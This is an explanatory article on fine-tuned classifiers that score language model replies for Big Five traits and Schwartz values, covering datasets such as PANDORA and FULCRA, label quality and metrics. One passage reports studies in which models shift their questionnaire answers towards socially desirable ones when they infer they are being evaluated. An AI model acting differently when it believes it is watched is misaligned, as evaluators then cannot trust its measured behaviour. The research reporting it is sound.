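# Fine-tuned classifiers as scorers of language model responses for personality and human values

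## What is being scored, and why a classifier is used

Readers recognise personality and values in text written by large language models, and may find a reply cautious, warm, rebellious or status-minded. One way to measure this at scale is to train a classifier on text already labelled for traits or values, then run it on the replies of the model being studied. A scorer is any model that takes in a text and outputs a label or number for a trait or value. The subject model is the model whose replies are scored.

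*Value FULCRA* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023) gives two replies to the question "How much do hitmen cost?" The first warns that hiring a hitman is illegal and discusses help for anyone in danger. The second quotes a price range and lists paid extras. On "security", one of ten basic values in a widely used psychological theory, the first reply is labelled +1 and the second −1. A +1 means that the reply clearly fits the value, a −1 that it undermines it, and a 0 that there is no obvious connection. The second reply is also labelled +1 for "achievement", presumably because it does what was asked, so the labels do not show whether a reply is good or bad overall.

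GPT-4 produced most of the labels in this dataset, with human correction, and Yao and colleagues then trained classifiers on them. Each classifier takes in the question, the reply and the definition of one value, and outputs −1, 0 or +1, so scoring a reply on ten values takes ten runs. Each score combines relevance (whether the text bears on security at all, for example) and valence (whether it supports security, opposes it or stays neutral), which other scorers judge separately. The score describes the text, not an inner state of the model that wrote it.

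### The frameworks behind the labels

A framework is a psychological theory that supplies the list of labels. The usual framework for personality is the Big Five, which places a person on five continuous scales: openness (curiosity, willingness to consider new ideas), conscientiousness (diligence, self-control), extraversion (energy, boldness, sociability), agreeableness (kindness) and neuroticism (proneness to anxiety and low mood).

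The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) sorts people into sixteen types, such as INTJ, by placing each person on one side of four pairs (introversion or extraversion, sensing or intuition, thinking or feeling, judging or perceiving). The evidence for distinct types is weak. McCrae and Costa (1989), in *Reinterpreting the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator from the perspective of the five-factor model*, compared the MBTI with Big Five ratings for 468 adults and found no sign of them. The four MBTI scales behaved like continuous dimensions and captured aspects of four of the Big Five. Two people with nearly identical scores near the middle of a scale can therefore get opposite MBTI labels, and a classifier trained on their writing has to treat them as opposites. The MBTI is still used in text classification largely because so many people state their type online.

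Values differ in kind from traits. In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines them as desirable goals that hold across situations and that people rank by importance. His theory has ten values in four higher-order groups.

| Value | Central goal | Higher-order group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
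| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that could harm others or break norms | Conservation |
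| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |

The ten values form a circle, so universalism at the bottom of the table is next to self-direction at the top. Neighbouring values share a motivation, and values on opposite sides conflict. For example, pursuing personal success tends to get in the way of helping others, whereas pursuing success and pursuing power reinforce each other. The groups therefore form two opposed pairs, openness to change against conservation and self-enhancement against self-transcendence. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from samples in 67 nations. In a later summary, Schwartz (2022) puts tradition and conformity in one wedge of the circle, with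 tradition nearer the rim because it conflicts more strongly with the opposite values. *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (2012), by Schwartz and co-authors, divided the ten values into 19 narrower ones and tested the new list on 6,059 people in ten countries.

Researchers can use the circle to catch a bad scorer, such as one whose scores for power and benevolence rise and fall together over thousands of texts. The circle also suggests where even a good scorer will make mistakes. Benevolence and universalism, for example, differ mainly in whose welfare is at stake, and a short reply may not make that clear.

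Moral Foundations Theory covers only moral judgment. Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other social psychologists proposed five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (called "sanctity" in some papers). A 2023 revision split fairness into equality (equal treatment and outcomes) and proportionality (reward in line with contribution). The theory describes what people treat as moral matters, not whether they are right to do so.

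### Three ways to measure a subject model

The most direct method is a self-report questionnaire. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, gave eight open models standard questionnaires such as the 44-item Big Five Inventory. The model receives a statement and a scale from 1 to 5, and outputs a number. The researchers then average the numbers for each trait. They ran every item twice, once with the scale in each direction, because the order of the options can change the answer.

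A prompted judge can score free text. It is a general language model that gets its labelling instructions in a prompt, with no training for the task. In *Quantifying AI Psychology*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) had nine models respond in their own words to short real-life scenarios, then used GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B to grade each answer from 1 to 5 on the Big Five. The two judges agreed closely, with a weighted kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.86. This is only partly reassuring, because two judges that learned from similar text can make the same mistakes.

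A trained classifier does the same job as a judge model, but it learns the task from labelled examples. It is usually small and takes little compute to run. Because its weights don't change, another team can rerun it years later and get the same labels, which can't be guaranteed with a commercial model behind an interface. However, it depends on the text it was trained on. Yao, Yi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Value Compass Benchmarks* that strong proprietary judges lean towards common values and adapt poorly to other value systems, while small fine-tuned scorers are less reliable when a value is expressed in unfamiliar phrasing. Their platform combines a large model with a small fine-tuned one.

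Classifiers also replaced cruder tools that counted words from expert-written lists. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2024) shows how word counting fails on a blog post. It counted the word "money" towards power, although the blogger had merely picked up some money. It also missed the blogger's pleasure at a teacher's praise, a fairly plain sign of achievement, because no listed word appeared.

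### Why researchers turned from questionnaires to free text

A questionnaire requires the subject model to choose from a fixed list of answers, and models often do not. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) studied the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Ten of the twelve earlier studies they found had used prompts that pushed the model to choose. Röttger and colleagues tested ten models of the time without such prompts. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers, and even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, failed to pick an option about a quarter of the time. In a sample of 100 of these invalid answers, 63% argued both sides of the statement and only 6% were refusals. An unforced answer that argues both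 sides is informative, but a forced-choice format discards it.

A second problem was that answers depended on how the question was worded. Röttger and colleagues kept the statements fixed and varied only the question before them. When they asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" the statement, its position on the test moved further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Across ten such paraphrases, it gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and sensitivity varies with the model and with what the experimenter changes. *CAPE* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo kept stable Big Five profiles when the order of the questions changed, while the profiles of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B shifted markedly. A model that passes one robustness check may therefore still fail another, as the GPT-3.5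 family did when questions were reworded.

Social desirability can also bias questionnaire scores. *The Personality Trap* (2026) cites work by Salecha and colleagues in which several families of models moved towards the socially desirable end of Big Five scales once they could infer that they were being evaluated. Questionnaire items make that inference easy. Song and colleagues found that the items contain words that reveal the trait being measured. When they rewrote the items to hide the trait, answers to items on the same trait became less consistent. The models had probably seemed to have stable dispositions partly because they recognised the topic.

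Better questionnaires can repair some of this. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, had nine models play 50 invented personas with known Big Five profiles, and gave each persona the same questionnaire under two instructions, one to answer honestly and one to make the best possible impression. The gap between the two sets of scores measures how far the answers bend. With ordinary rating scales the gap was large. Okada and colleagues then paired statements about different traits that were equally flattering and asked which fitted better. The gap shrank substantially, and the scores still largely recovered the intended profiles. (This is forced choice too, but here the comparison removes the flattering option, whereas the Political Compass format removes the neutral one.)

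Any questionnaire, however it is redesigned, collects a model's statements about itself. Yao and colleagues argue in the *Value Compass* paper that such tests mostly measure what a model knows about values, and much less how it behaves. A model may well give the approved answer to a question about security and still tell a user what a hitman costs. Questionnaire scores often disagree with scores from free text.

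Free text, by contrast, has to be labelled. Song and colleagues avoid this step because they consider it highly prone to error. Instead, they calculate the probability that each subject model assigns to prewritten replies, which human raters had already linked to particular values. This method requires access to the model's probabilities, so they tested only open models. With a closed commercial model, researchers can usually see little beyond the text.

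### Encoders, generative models and fine-tuning

Subject models and prompted judges are generative language models. As Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, put it in their review of the field, such a model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given all the text so far:

P(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) = f(x₍<ₜ₎; θ)

Here xₜ is the next token, x₍<ₜ₎ is all the tokens before it, and θ is the model's weights, typically billions of adjustable numbers. The model writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. It learns its weights in pre-training by predicting the next token over a very large body of text.

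An encoder model such as BERT, RoBERTa or DeBERTa is also a transformer, but it does not generate text. It takes in a whole passage at once, interprets each word using the words on both sides of it, and outputs a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers that represents the passage. In pre-training, it typically learns to fill in words that have been blanked out. The vector holds much information about the passage, but nothing in it yet corresponds to "security".

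Fine-tuning makes that connection. For an encoder, researchers add a small layer that turns the vector into one score per label. They then train the model on labelled examples, usually adjusting the encoder's weights as well as the new layer's, so that the correct label scores higher. For a generative model, they can keep the architecture unchanged and train the model further to produce the correct label as the next token after a text. Ye, Xie and colleagues did this with Llama-3-8B. Their scorer takes a value and a statement and generates one label for relevance and another for valence. Each label has a probability, so the output can be a graded score rather than just a category.

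The two designs can also be combined. In the FULCRA experiments, Yao and colleagues put the same kind of classification layer on DeBERTa-large and on Llama-2-7B, a generative model many times larger. Accuracy was 82.7% with DeBERTa-large and 83.2% with Llama-2-7B.

### How to read the scores of a scorer

Figures like these measure agreement with the labels in a test set, so they can be no better than the labels. They also depend heavily on how common each label is. Suppose human annotators have judged 100 replies and found that 10 of them oppose security. A scorer labels the same replies, with this invented result:

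| | Scorer: opposes | Scorer: does not oppose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators: opposes | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Annotators: does not oppose | 6 | 84 | 90 |

Accuracy is the share of all replies on which the scorer's label matches the annotators' label, which is (6 + 84) / 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged replies that the scorer was right to flag, 6 of 12, or 0.50. Recall is the share of truly opposing replies that the scorer flagged, 6 of 10, or 0.60. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 / (0.50 + 0.60), or about 0.55.

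A scorer that always outputs "does not oppose" also has 90% accuracy, but it is useless because it never detects opposition. Macro F1 separates the two scorers. It is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The first scorer has an F1 of 0.55 on "opposes" and 0.94 on "does not oppose", for a macro F1 of 0.74. The useless one has 0 and 0.95, for a macro F1 of 0.47. With ten Schwartz values, researchers often average over the values in the same way.

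AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to scorers that output a graded score before a cut-off turns it into a label. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. In the example there are 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs, so an AUC of 0.80 would mean that the opposing reply scores higher in 720 of them, while random scoring would give an AUC of about 0.50.

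For continuous targets, such as a Big Five score, the common measure is R-squared:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is a person's true score, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average of the true scores. A value of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone. On new text R-squared can fall below zero, which means that guessing the average would have worked better.

The FULCRA results show why the choice of measure matters. Across the five models that Yao and colleagues trained, accuracy ranged from 93.5% to 95.2% on stimulation and from 58.3% to 71.6% on security. The higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that stimulation is easier to score. Stimulation seldom comes up in replies to questions about topics such as hitmen, so a scorer could probably get close to those figures by answering 0 every time. Security comes up constantly in such replies, and the scorer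 has to distinguish a reply that warns the user from one that lists prices.

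## Training data and where the labels come from

A classifier learns to reproduce its training labels, so the meaning of its scores depends on who assigned those labels and what they were looking at. Some researchers label everything a person wrote with that person's own questionnaire result, which trains the classifier to predict what the writer is like. Others ask readers to judge one text at a time, and the classifier learns to predict the impression a text gives. In 2023, two teams had GPT-4 do most of the judging, with people checking part of its output. A classifier trained on those labels learns to predict how GPT-4 would label a text.

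### Labels from the author's own questionnaire

One of the oldest datasets still in use is Essays, which contains about 2,500 stream-of-consciousness essays by students, with each writer's Big Five scores. Its source is uncertain. *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev, 2021), a review of 220 articles, points out that researchers usually credit a 1999 study that collected its essays between 1992 and 1998, but the dates in the data run from 1997 to 2004. Two studies could be the source, and both report at least two essays per student. If essays by one student are in both the training set and the test set, a classifier can do well by recognising that student's style or favourite subjects. It is unclear whether this happens, because *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (Gjurković, 2025)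 lists the dataset as 2,467 texts by 2,467 authors.

The Facebook app myPersonality produced a much larger dataset. Volunteers completed questionnaires and donated their data, which provided 15.4 million texts and Big Five scores for about 75,000 people. Outside researchers lost access in 2018, and only a sample of 250 users remains public.

*PANDORA Talks* (Gjurković, Karan and colleagues, 2020) filled part of the gap with PANDORA, a dataset of 17.6 million Reddit comments by 10,288 users. Of these, 9,084 had stated their MBTI type and 1,608 had reported Big Five scores. Because 393 users had given both, the team could test whether MBTI labels help to predict the Big Five.

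MBTI types were easy to find because people on personality forums put them in the short tag beside their username. Big Five results took far more work because people had taken about a dozen different online tests and pasted or paraphrased the results into comments as raw scores, percentiles or words such as "rock-bottom". The team searched for comments that named three of the traits, identified the test from the link in the original post, and extracted the numbers with patterns written for each test. They checked every result by hand and extracted about a fifth of them manually. Where a post had no link, a small classifier predicted the test from the wording (with a macro F1 of 81.4%), which added about 600 users.

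Finally, the team put all the scores on a percentile scale. The label still depends partly on which test a person took, because the tests use different comparison groups. One site ranks each person against everyone who took the test there, and another may use a sample of students and adjust for age and gender.

Interview transcripts are closer to ordinary conversation. *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) used semi-structured interviews with 518 adults, although its counts of men and women add up to 553. Each person spoke for about 15 minutes in total, on subjects such as daily activities and difficult experiences, and completed the BFI-10, a ten-item Big Five questionnaire.

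All of these labels describe a person, and a single text reveals little about that person. The 1,608 PANDORA users with Big Five scores wrote more than 3 million comments, but every comment by the same user has the same five scores. A user's two-word thank-you has the same neuroticism label as their long post about a sleepless night. The dataset therefore has only 1,608 independent examples for the Big Five.

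Pooling the comments helps only somewhat. Gjurković and colleagues used up to 1,000 comments per user, and with the best features for each trait, the correlation between predicted and reported scores ranged from 0.27 for openness to 0.39 for extraversion. A correlation of 0.39 accounts for about 15% of the variation between people. Zhu and colleagues tried prompting, fine-tuning and text embeddings on their interviews, and every correlation stayed below 0.26. Novikov and colleagues put the credible upper limit at 0.42 to 0.48, depending on the trait, based on studies that kept training and test data properly apart. By comparison, two different Big Five questionnaires usually correlate at 0.6 to 0.9. A single reply of a hundred words will give a much rougher estimate of a person than a thousand comments do.

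A classifier trained on author labels estimates the questionnaire score of a person who would write a given text, but when a language model wrote the text, there is no such person. The model's own questionnaire answers can't replace that person's score, since they can shift with the wording of the question. Researchers can still use the classifier to compare two models, but the people in the training set define the scale.

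### Who is in PANDORA

PANDORA covers only people who took a personality test and posted the result, or who displayed their type on a forum about types. They are not a typical group. The table compares the share of users on one side of each MBTI pair with the US population estimates that Gjurković cites.

| MBTI side | US population | PANDORA users with a type |
|---|---|---|
| Introversion | 50.7% | 78.8% |
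| Intuition | 26.7% | 88.6% |
| Thinking | 40.2% | 64.5% |
| Perceiving | 45.9% | 58.6% |

Four types (INTP, INTJ, INFP and INFJ) make up 75% of these users. Only 29 users are ESFJ, a type that accounts for about 12% of the US population. The Big Five scores are also skewed. An average percentile should be near 50, but the users average 62.5 for openness, 42.4 for agreeableness, 40.2 for conscientiousness and 37.4 for extraversion. Only neuroticism, at 49.8, is close to 50. The users are also young, with a mean age of about 26 among those who gave their age, and mostly from English-speaking countries. A classifier trained on this data has few extraverted or sensing writers to learn from, and all of them are Reddit users.

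How the team found these people also affects what the text contains. Gjurković ranked the features that best separated extraverts from introverts in MBTI9k, the earlier Reddit dataset that PANDORA builds on. Words about friends and social life ranked near the top, as one would hope, but so did the phrase "i'm an extrovert", which a language model is unlikely to write when answering, for example, a question about tax.

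Age and gender are probably a bigger problem, because they are much easier to detect in writing than personality. From the same Reddit comments, Gjurković and colleagues predicted age with a correlation of 0.75 and gender with a macro F1 of 0.90. Both are related to personality. Women in PANDORA average 44.1 on agreeableness and men 38.9, so a classifier can gain some accuracy on agreeableness just by detecting gender. Gjurković describes an extreme case in which every highly open user in a dataset is male, and a classifier learns to treat talk of sports and cars as a sign of openness. Researchers could control for this if they knew everyone's age and gender, but of the 1,608 users with Big Five scores, only 599 have a known gender and 638 a known age.

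Gender classifiers can also confuse personality type with gender. Gjurković and colleagues trained a gender classifier on separate Reddit data, and it misclassified 14.4% of the women in PANDORA and 8.1% of the men. Among the women it classified correctly, 47% had a "thinking" type, compared with 64% of the women it took for men. Among the men it classified correctly, 61% were thinking types, compared with 29% of the men it took for women. The classifier's cues for gender evidently overlap with the cues for thinking and feeling. A scorer that relies on such cues will turn a subject model's writing style into a personality score, even though the model has no age or gender.

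### Labels from readers

Readers can judge a text without knowing who wrote it, or whether a person wrote it at all. Their labels therefore suit model output better than self-ratings do, although they measure something different. Novikov and colleagues report that people's self-ratings correlate with ratings by those who know them well. Strangers agree with one another, but much less with the person's self-ratings.

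Researchers call the personality that strangers perceive in someone "apparent personality". In the largest such dataset, crowdworkers compared 10,000 short video clips in pairs. Each clip has its own score, so two clips of the same speaker can have different scores. Scoring a language model's replies separately is also sensible, because it doesn't assume a stable character behind them. But this approach requires care with the test set. In the video dataset, more than 80% of the validation and test clips came from videos that had also supplied training clips, so a model could score well partly by recognising the speaker.

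Labels for values have usually come from readers. *ValueNet* (2021), one of two especially common datasets, contains short descriptions of social situations found by searching for value-related keywords. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 16 datasets on morals and values, lists *ValueNet* at 21,374 scenarios. Each scenario is paired with one of Schwartz's ten values, and four crowdworkers from a pool of 443 labelled it +1, 0 or −1.

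It is somewhat unclear what those numbers mean. Chen and colleagues take them to show whether the text supports the value, is unrelated to it or opposes it, while *ValueNet* describes the label as "the annotator's attitude through a specific value lens". In a hypothetical scenario paired with achievement, someone turns down a promotion to stay near their parents. A worker asked whether the text goes against achievement would probably say yes, but a worker asked for their attitude might approve of the choice. A scorer trained on a mixture of the two readings will not distinguish them clearly. The keyword search probably matters too, because it favours situations that name a value outright over those that only imply it.

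Webis-22 consists of 5,270 arguments from four cultural regions. Each has a premise, a conclusion, and a stance for or against the conclusion. At least three crowdworkers marked the values in each argument from a list of 54, which can also be grouped into 20, 4 or 2 broader categories. The labels record only whether a value is relevant, so an argument that appeals to tradition and one that attacks it can both be labeled 1 for tradition. A later collection, Touché23-ValueEval, adds religious texts and political discussion.

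### How far the readers agree

In ValueNet, the annotators agreed on 64.9% of judgements. Fleiss' kappa corrects this figure for chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected if the annotators had assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. ValueNet's kappa is 0.48, which implies a Pₑ of about 0.33. The annotators' agreement was therefore a little under halfway between chance and perfect. Agreement for Webis-22 is about the same, at 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure.

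Carelessness explains some of this, but people also read texts differently, and a single final label hides the difference. One argument in Webis-22 is that homeschooling should be banned because it denies children life skills and contact with their peers. The annotators marked it as relevant to tradition, but Chen and colleagues' prompted judge did not, and they consider its answer plausible. In another of their datasets, which uses Moral Foundations Theory with liberty as an extra foundation, crowdworkers did not mark the sentence "People should be free to choose their preferred relationships" as about liberty, though that seems to be its subject. On data like this, a scorer may well be right when it disagrees with the label, and perfect agreement would mean it had learned the annotators' mistakes.

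### Labels from GPT-4

Human annotation is slow, especially when the list of values is long. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 generate the labels for a dataset called ValuePrism. They started with 1.3 million queries that people had submitted to Delphi, a public demo of a moral-judgement model, and filtered them down to 31,000 short situations such as "Telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings". For each situation, GPT-4 listed relevant values, rights and duties in its own words, explained each one, and stated whether it supports the action (as the friend's well-being does here), opposes it (as honesty does) or could go either way. ValuePrism has 218,000 entries, of which about 98,000 are values. Because GPT-4 was not restricted to a fixed framework, these include some 4,200 distinct values.

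Sorensen and colleagues then had crowdworkers check a tenth of the data. All three annotators accepted the value, right or duty in 91% of cases, and the supports-or-opposes label in 87%. These figures are far higher than the agreement on ValueNet or Webis-22, but the annotators had an easier task. They saw GPT-4's answer and explanation and judged whether they were acceptable, so many different answers could have passed. The team also asked 613 people from varied backgrounds whether they agreed with the entries for 100 situations, and found no statistically significant differences between groups. This is reassuring, although failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that the groups agree.

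Nobody judged whether the examples of irrelevant values were actually irrelevant. For the relevance task, Sorensen and colleagues counted the values GPT-4 listed for a situation as relevant, and drew the irrelevant examples at random from the lists for other situations. GPT-4 named only about three values per situation on average, so a value that it left out can be labeled irrelevant even if it bears on the situation. Most of the irrelevant examples are also easy, like economic well-being for the lie to a friend, which gives a classifier little practice on borderline cases.

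### Building FULCRA from model replies

The datasets described so far contain text written by people, but a scorer of subject models has to read model responses. Most of the texts with value labels are also short. Chen and colleagues count an average of 18 tokens per ValueNet scenario and 28 per Webis-22 argument. Model answers in ValEval, a later benchmark that draws partly on FULCRA, average 109 tokens. An answer of that length can express several values at once, or warn against something in one sentence and help with it in the next. Yao and colleagues built FULCRA because earlier value datasets consisted of human utterances, and because they thought everyday opinions were too far from the situations that matter for AI safety.

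The starting data was 5,000 replies to 2,500 red-teaming questions, which are meant to provoke harmful output. The questions came from BeaverTails, a safety dataset that already had pairs of replies by various open models, and the sample covered every type of risk in the dataset.

The labeling starts with 58 concrete items grouped under the ten Schwartz values. Items such as "have privacy" or "be honest" are easier to judge than an abstraction like self-direction. (The prompts in the paper's appendix list 54, because the team dropped items without a clear link to one value.) Each item gets +1, 0 or −1, and these labels are then converted into labels for the ten values. Yao and colleagues don't say how they label a value when a reply supports one of its items and opposes another.

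GPT-4 labelled every reply five times, each time with a different prompt:

1. Pick out the relevant items from the full list and label them.
2. Do the same with the list split in two, with openness to change and self-enhancement in one half and conservation and self-transcendence in the other.
3. Go through all the items one by one.
4. Answer in the role of an expert in psychology and sociology.
5. Work from a reordered list, because the position of an item can affect the answer.

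Every prompt defined the theory, gave worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. In one example, a parent asks how to put a tracker on a daughter's phone, and the model explains how. The reply opposes independence, freedom of action and privacy, and strongly supports family security. On the ten values, it scores −1 for self-direction and +1 for security.

A majority vote combined the five answers. For each value i, the final label is

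vᵢ = argmax over l ∈ {−1, 0, +1} of Σⱼ I(vᵢʲ = l)

where vᵢʲ is the label from prompt j, and I is 1 if that label equals l and 0 otherwise. In words, the label with the most votes wins. If three prompts give +1 for security and two give 0, the label is +1. (Five votes on three options can tie at two each, and the paper gives no rule for that.)

In the last step, Yao and colleagues calculated how far the five answers strayed from the combined one. Where they disagreed too much, three annotators with master's degrees in psychology saw the reply with GPT-4's combined labels and revised them. The cut-off is confusing because the formula gives higher numbers for more disagreement, but Yao and colleagues describe the result as a measure of consistency and say they sent samples below 0.6 to the annotators. They clearly meant to send the samples with the most disagreement. They do not report how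 many replies the annotators corrected.

The two replies about the price of hitmen show what comes out at the end. These are their complete value vectors:

| Value | Reply that warns the user | Reply that lists prices |
|---|---|---|
| Security | +1 | −1 |
| Conformity | +1 | −1 |
| Benevolence | +1 | 0 |
| Achievement | 0 | +1 |
| The other six values | 0 | 0 |

The two replies have opposite labels for security and conformity. The 0 for benevolence in the second column is more debatable, because a reply that helps someone budget for a murder could reasonably get −1. A classifier trained on this example learns to give such a reply 0.

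### How good the FULCRA labels are

To check the labels, Yao and colleagues had the three annotators and GPT-4 label 200 samples from scratch. Two runs of GPT-4 with the same prompt agreed more than 80% of the time. GPT-4's labels from different prompts agreed with one another about as well as the annotators' labels did, at around 0.65 for the individual items and 0.72 for the ten values. They conclude that GPT-4 is as reliable as people on this task.

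GPT-4 labels replies as consistently as people do, but that doesn't show that it labels them as accurately. The labels from the five prompts aren't independent, because they all come from the same model. If GPT-4 mislabels conformity under one prompt, it may well do so under all five. Human reviewers won't catch an error shared by all five, because they see a reply only when the prompts produce different labels. The paper doesn't report how often GPT-4's labels agree with those that people assigned from scratch.

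In a second test, the annotators revised GPT-4's labels instead of labeling from scratch, and they agreed with one another much more. Yao and colleagues take this as evidence that the labels are valid, but anchoring would also raise agreement, since annotators who start from the same label and change little will end up with similar labels. The labels may still be good, but a classifier trained on them mostly learns how GPT-4 applied Schwartz's theory in 2023, and a high score on the test set means that it reproduces those judgments well.

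The choice of questions also limits the dataset. It makes the social values of conformity, benevolence and security common, and hedonism and stimulation rare. Achievement is even more common than the social values, because models usually try to complete the task.

The value labels also largely depend on whether a reply is safe. In a sample of 500, most safe replies aligned with security, conformity, benevolence and universalism, and unsafe replies usually opposed them. Yao and colleagues present this as a strength, since it means that basic values can describe known risks. But it also means that a classifier could get many of these labels right by detecting whether a reply is harmful, without distinguishing the four values from one another. Such a classifier would fail on ordinary requests, where nearly every reply is harmless. A weekend itinerary, for example, can favour excitement, comfort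 or local custom, and FULCRA has few examples of replies that differ in this way.

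## Encoder classifiers

An encoder classifier is an encoder model with a small classification layer on top, and training adjusts both to fit the labels in a dataset such as FULCRA.

### From a reply to a label

Suppose a classifier has to label the reply that lists a hitman's prices as −1, 0 or +1 for security. The software first splits the text into tokens and puts a special marker in front of them. Each token, including the marker, starts out as a vector. The encoder passes these vectors through a stack of layers (24 in BERT-large), and every layer updates each vector using all the others. The marker has no meaning of its own, so after the last layer its vector (1,024 numbers in BERT-large) can serve as a summary of the whole text.

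BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and the software usually drops anything beyond that. A long answer from a current model can run well past the limit, in which case its ending has no effect on the score.

The classification layer multiplies the summary vector by a set of weights:

z = Wh + b

Here h is the summary vector, W has one row of weights per label, and b has one constant per label. With three labels that makes 3 × 1,024 + 3 = 3,075 new numbers to learn, next to more than 300 million in the encoder. The results in z, known as logits, can be any size. The softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

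pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With invented logits, the output for the price list might look like this:

| Label for security | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (opposes) | 2.0 | 78.6% |
| 0 (no connection) | 0.5 | 17.5% |
| +1 (supports) | −1.0 | 3.9% |

The classifier outputs −1, the most probable label. During training, the software also computes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigned to the correct label. FULCRA's label for this reply is −1, so the loss is −ln(0.786), or 0.24. If the correct label were +1, the loss would be −ln(0.039), or 3.24. The software averages the loss over a small batch of examples, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average, and moves on to the next batch.

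Softmax suits labels that exclude each other, such as −1, 0 and +1 for a single value. It doesn't suit the question of which values a text bears on, because a text can bear on several at once or on none. For that, researchers put each logit through a sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which gives every value its own probability. The loss is then the sum, over all values, of

−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

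where y is 1 if the annotators marked the value and 0 if they didn't.

A threshold turns each probability into a yes or a no. Suppose the logit for achievement is −0.5, which gives a probability of 0.38. The answer is no with the usual threshold of 0.5, but yes with a threshold of 0.3. Researchers choose the threshold, rather than having it set by training, and a different choice can change the results considerably.

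### One model per label, or one for all

The simplest design is a separate classifier for each label. *StyEmp* (Fu, Chu and Kawahara, 2024) trains a copy of the encoder LUKE, a relative of RoBERTa, for each of the four MBTI pairs. A team can retrain one classifier without changing the others, but each added label requires another classifier.

A multi-label classifier has one encoder and one output per label, so a single run scores every label. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, scored all 19 values of Schwartz's refined theory this way, with a sigmoid on each output. All the labels are used to train the same encoder, which may help with the rare ones. However, the output layer is built for a fixed list of values, so adding a twentieth requires retraining.

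Regression suits continuous traits. The output layer produces one number for each trait, and the loss is the squared difference between that number and the true score. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BIG5-CHAT*, trained RoBERTa-large with five outputs, one for each of the Big Five. Regression preserves the difference between slightly and extremely extraverted, which a high/low label discards. However, when a text reveals little about a trait, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is close to the average score. Predictions for short texts therefore cluster near the average, and two subject models can look more alike than they are.

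A fourth design, used by the FULCRA evaluator, puts the definition of the value into the input, next to the text. The classifier then predicts whether the text supports, opposes or has no connection with the value described, so one layer with three outputs works for every value.

### The FULCRA evaluator

For a question p and a reply r, the evaluator of Yao and colleagues produces a vector of ten scores:

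E = [f(v₁, r, p), f(v₂, r, p), …, f(v₁₀, r, p)]

Here vᵢ is the definition of the i-th Schwartz value, and f is one run of the classifier, which outputs −1, 0 or +1. The input has to include the question because a reply such as "Sure, here's how" means little without it. Each reply takes ten runs, one for each value, instead of the single run a multi-label classifier needs, but every example trains the same layer. Yao and colleagues used 80% of their 5,000 replies for training, which gives 40,000 pairs of a reply and a value. They kept 10% for choosing settings and 10% for the final test.

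They compared five pre-trained models, all from 2023 or earlier. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for all ten values together and for four of them:

| Model | All ten | Stimulation | Tradition | Security | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 78.8 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| DeBERTa-large | 82.7 | 95.2 | 95.5 | 69.1 | 68.6 |
| BART-large | 76.8 | 93.9 | 94.4 | 59.3 | 54.9 |
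| OPT-1.3B | 77.3 | 93.5 | 95.1 | 58.3 | 60.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 83.2 | 94.4 | 96.3 | 71.6 | 63.0 |

OPT and Llama-2 are generative models with a classification layer on top. The choice of encoder made more difference than size. DeBERTa-large beat BERT-large by almost four points, while the much larger Llama-2-7B scored only half a point higher than DeBERTa-large. On a test set of 500 replies, half a point is about 25 labels out of 5,000. DeBERTa-large was also clearly better on benevolence.

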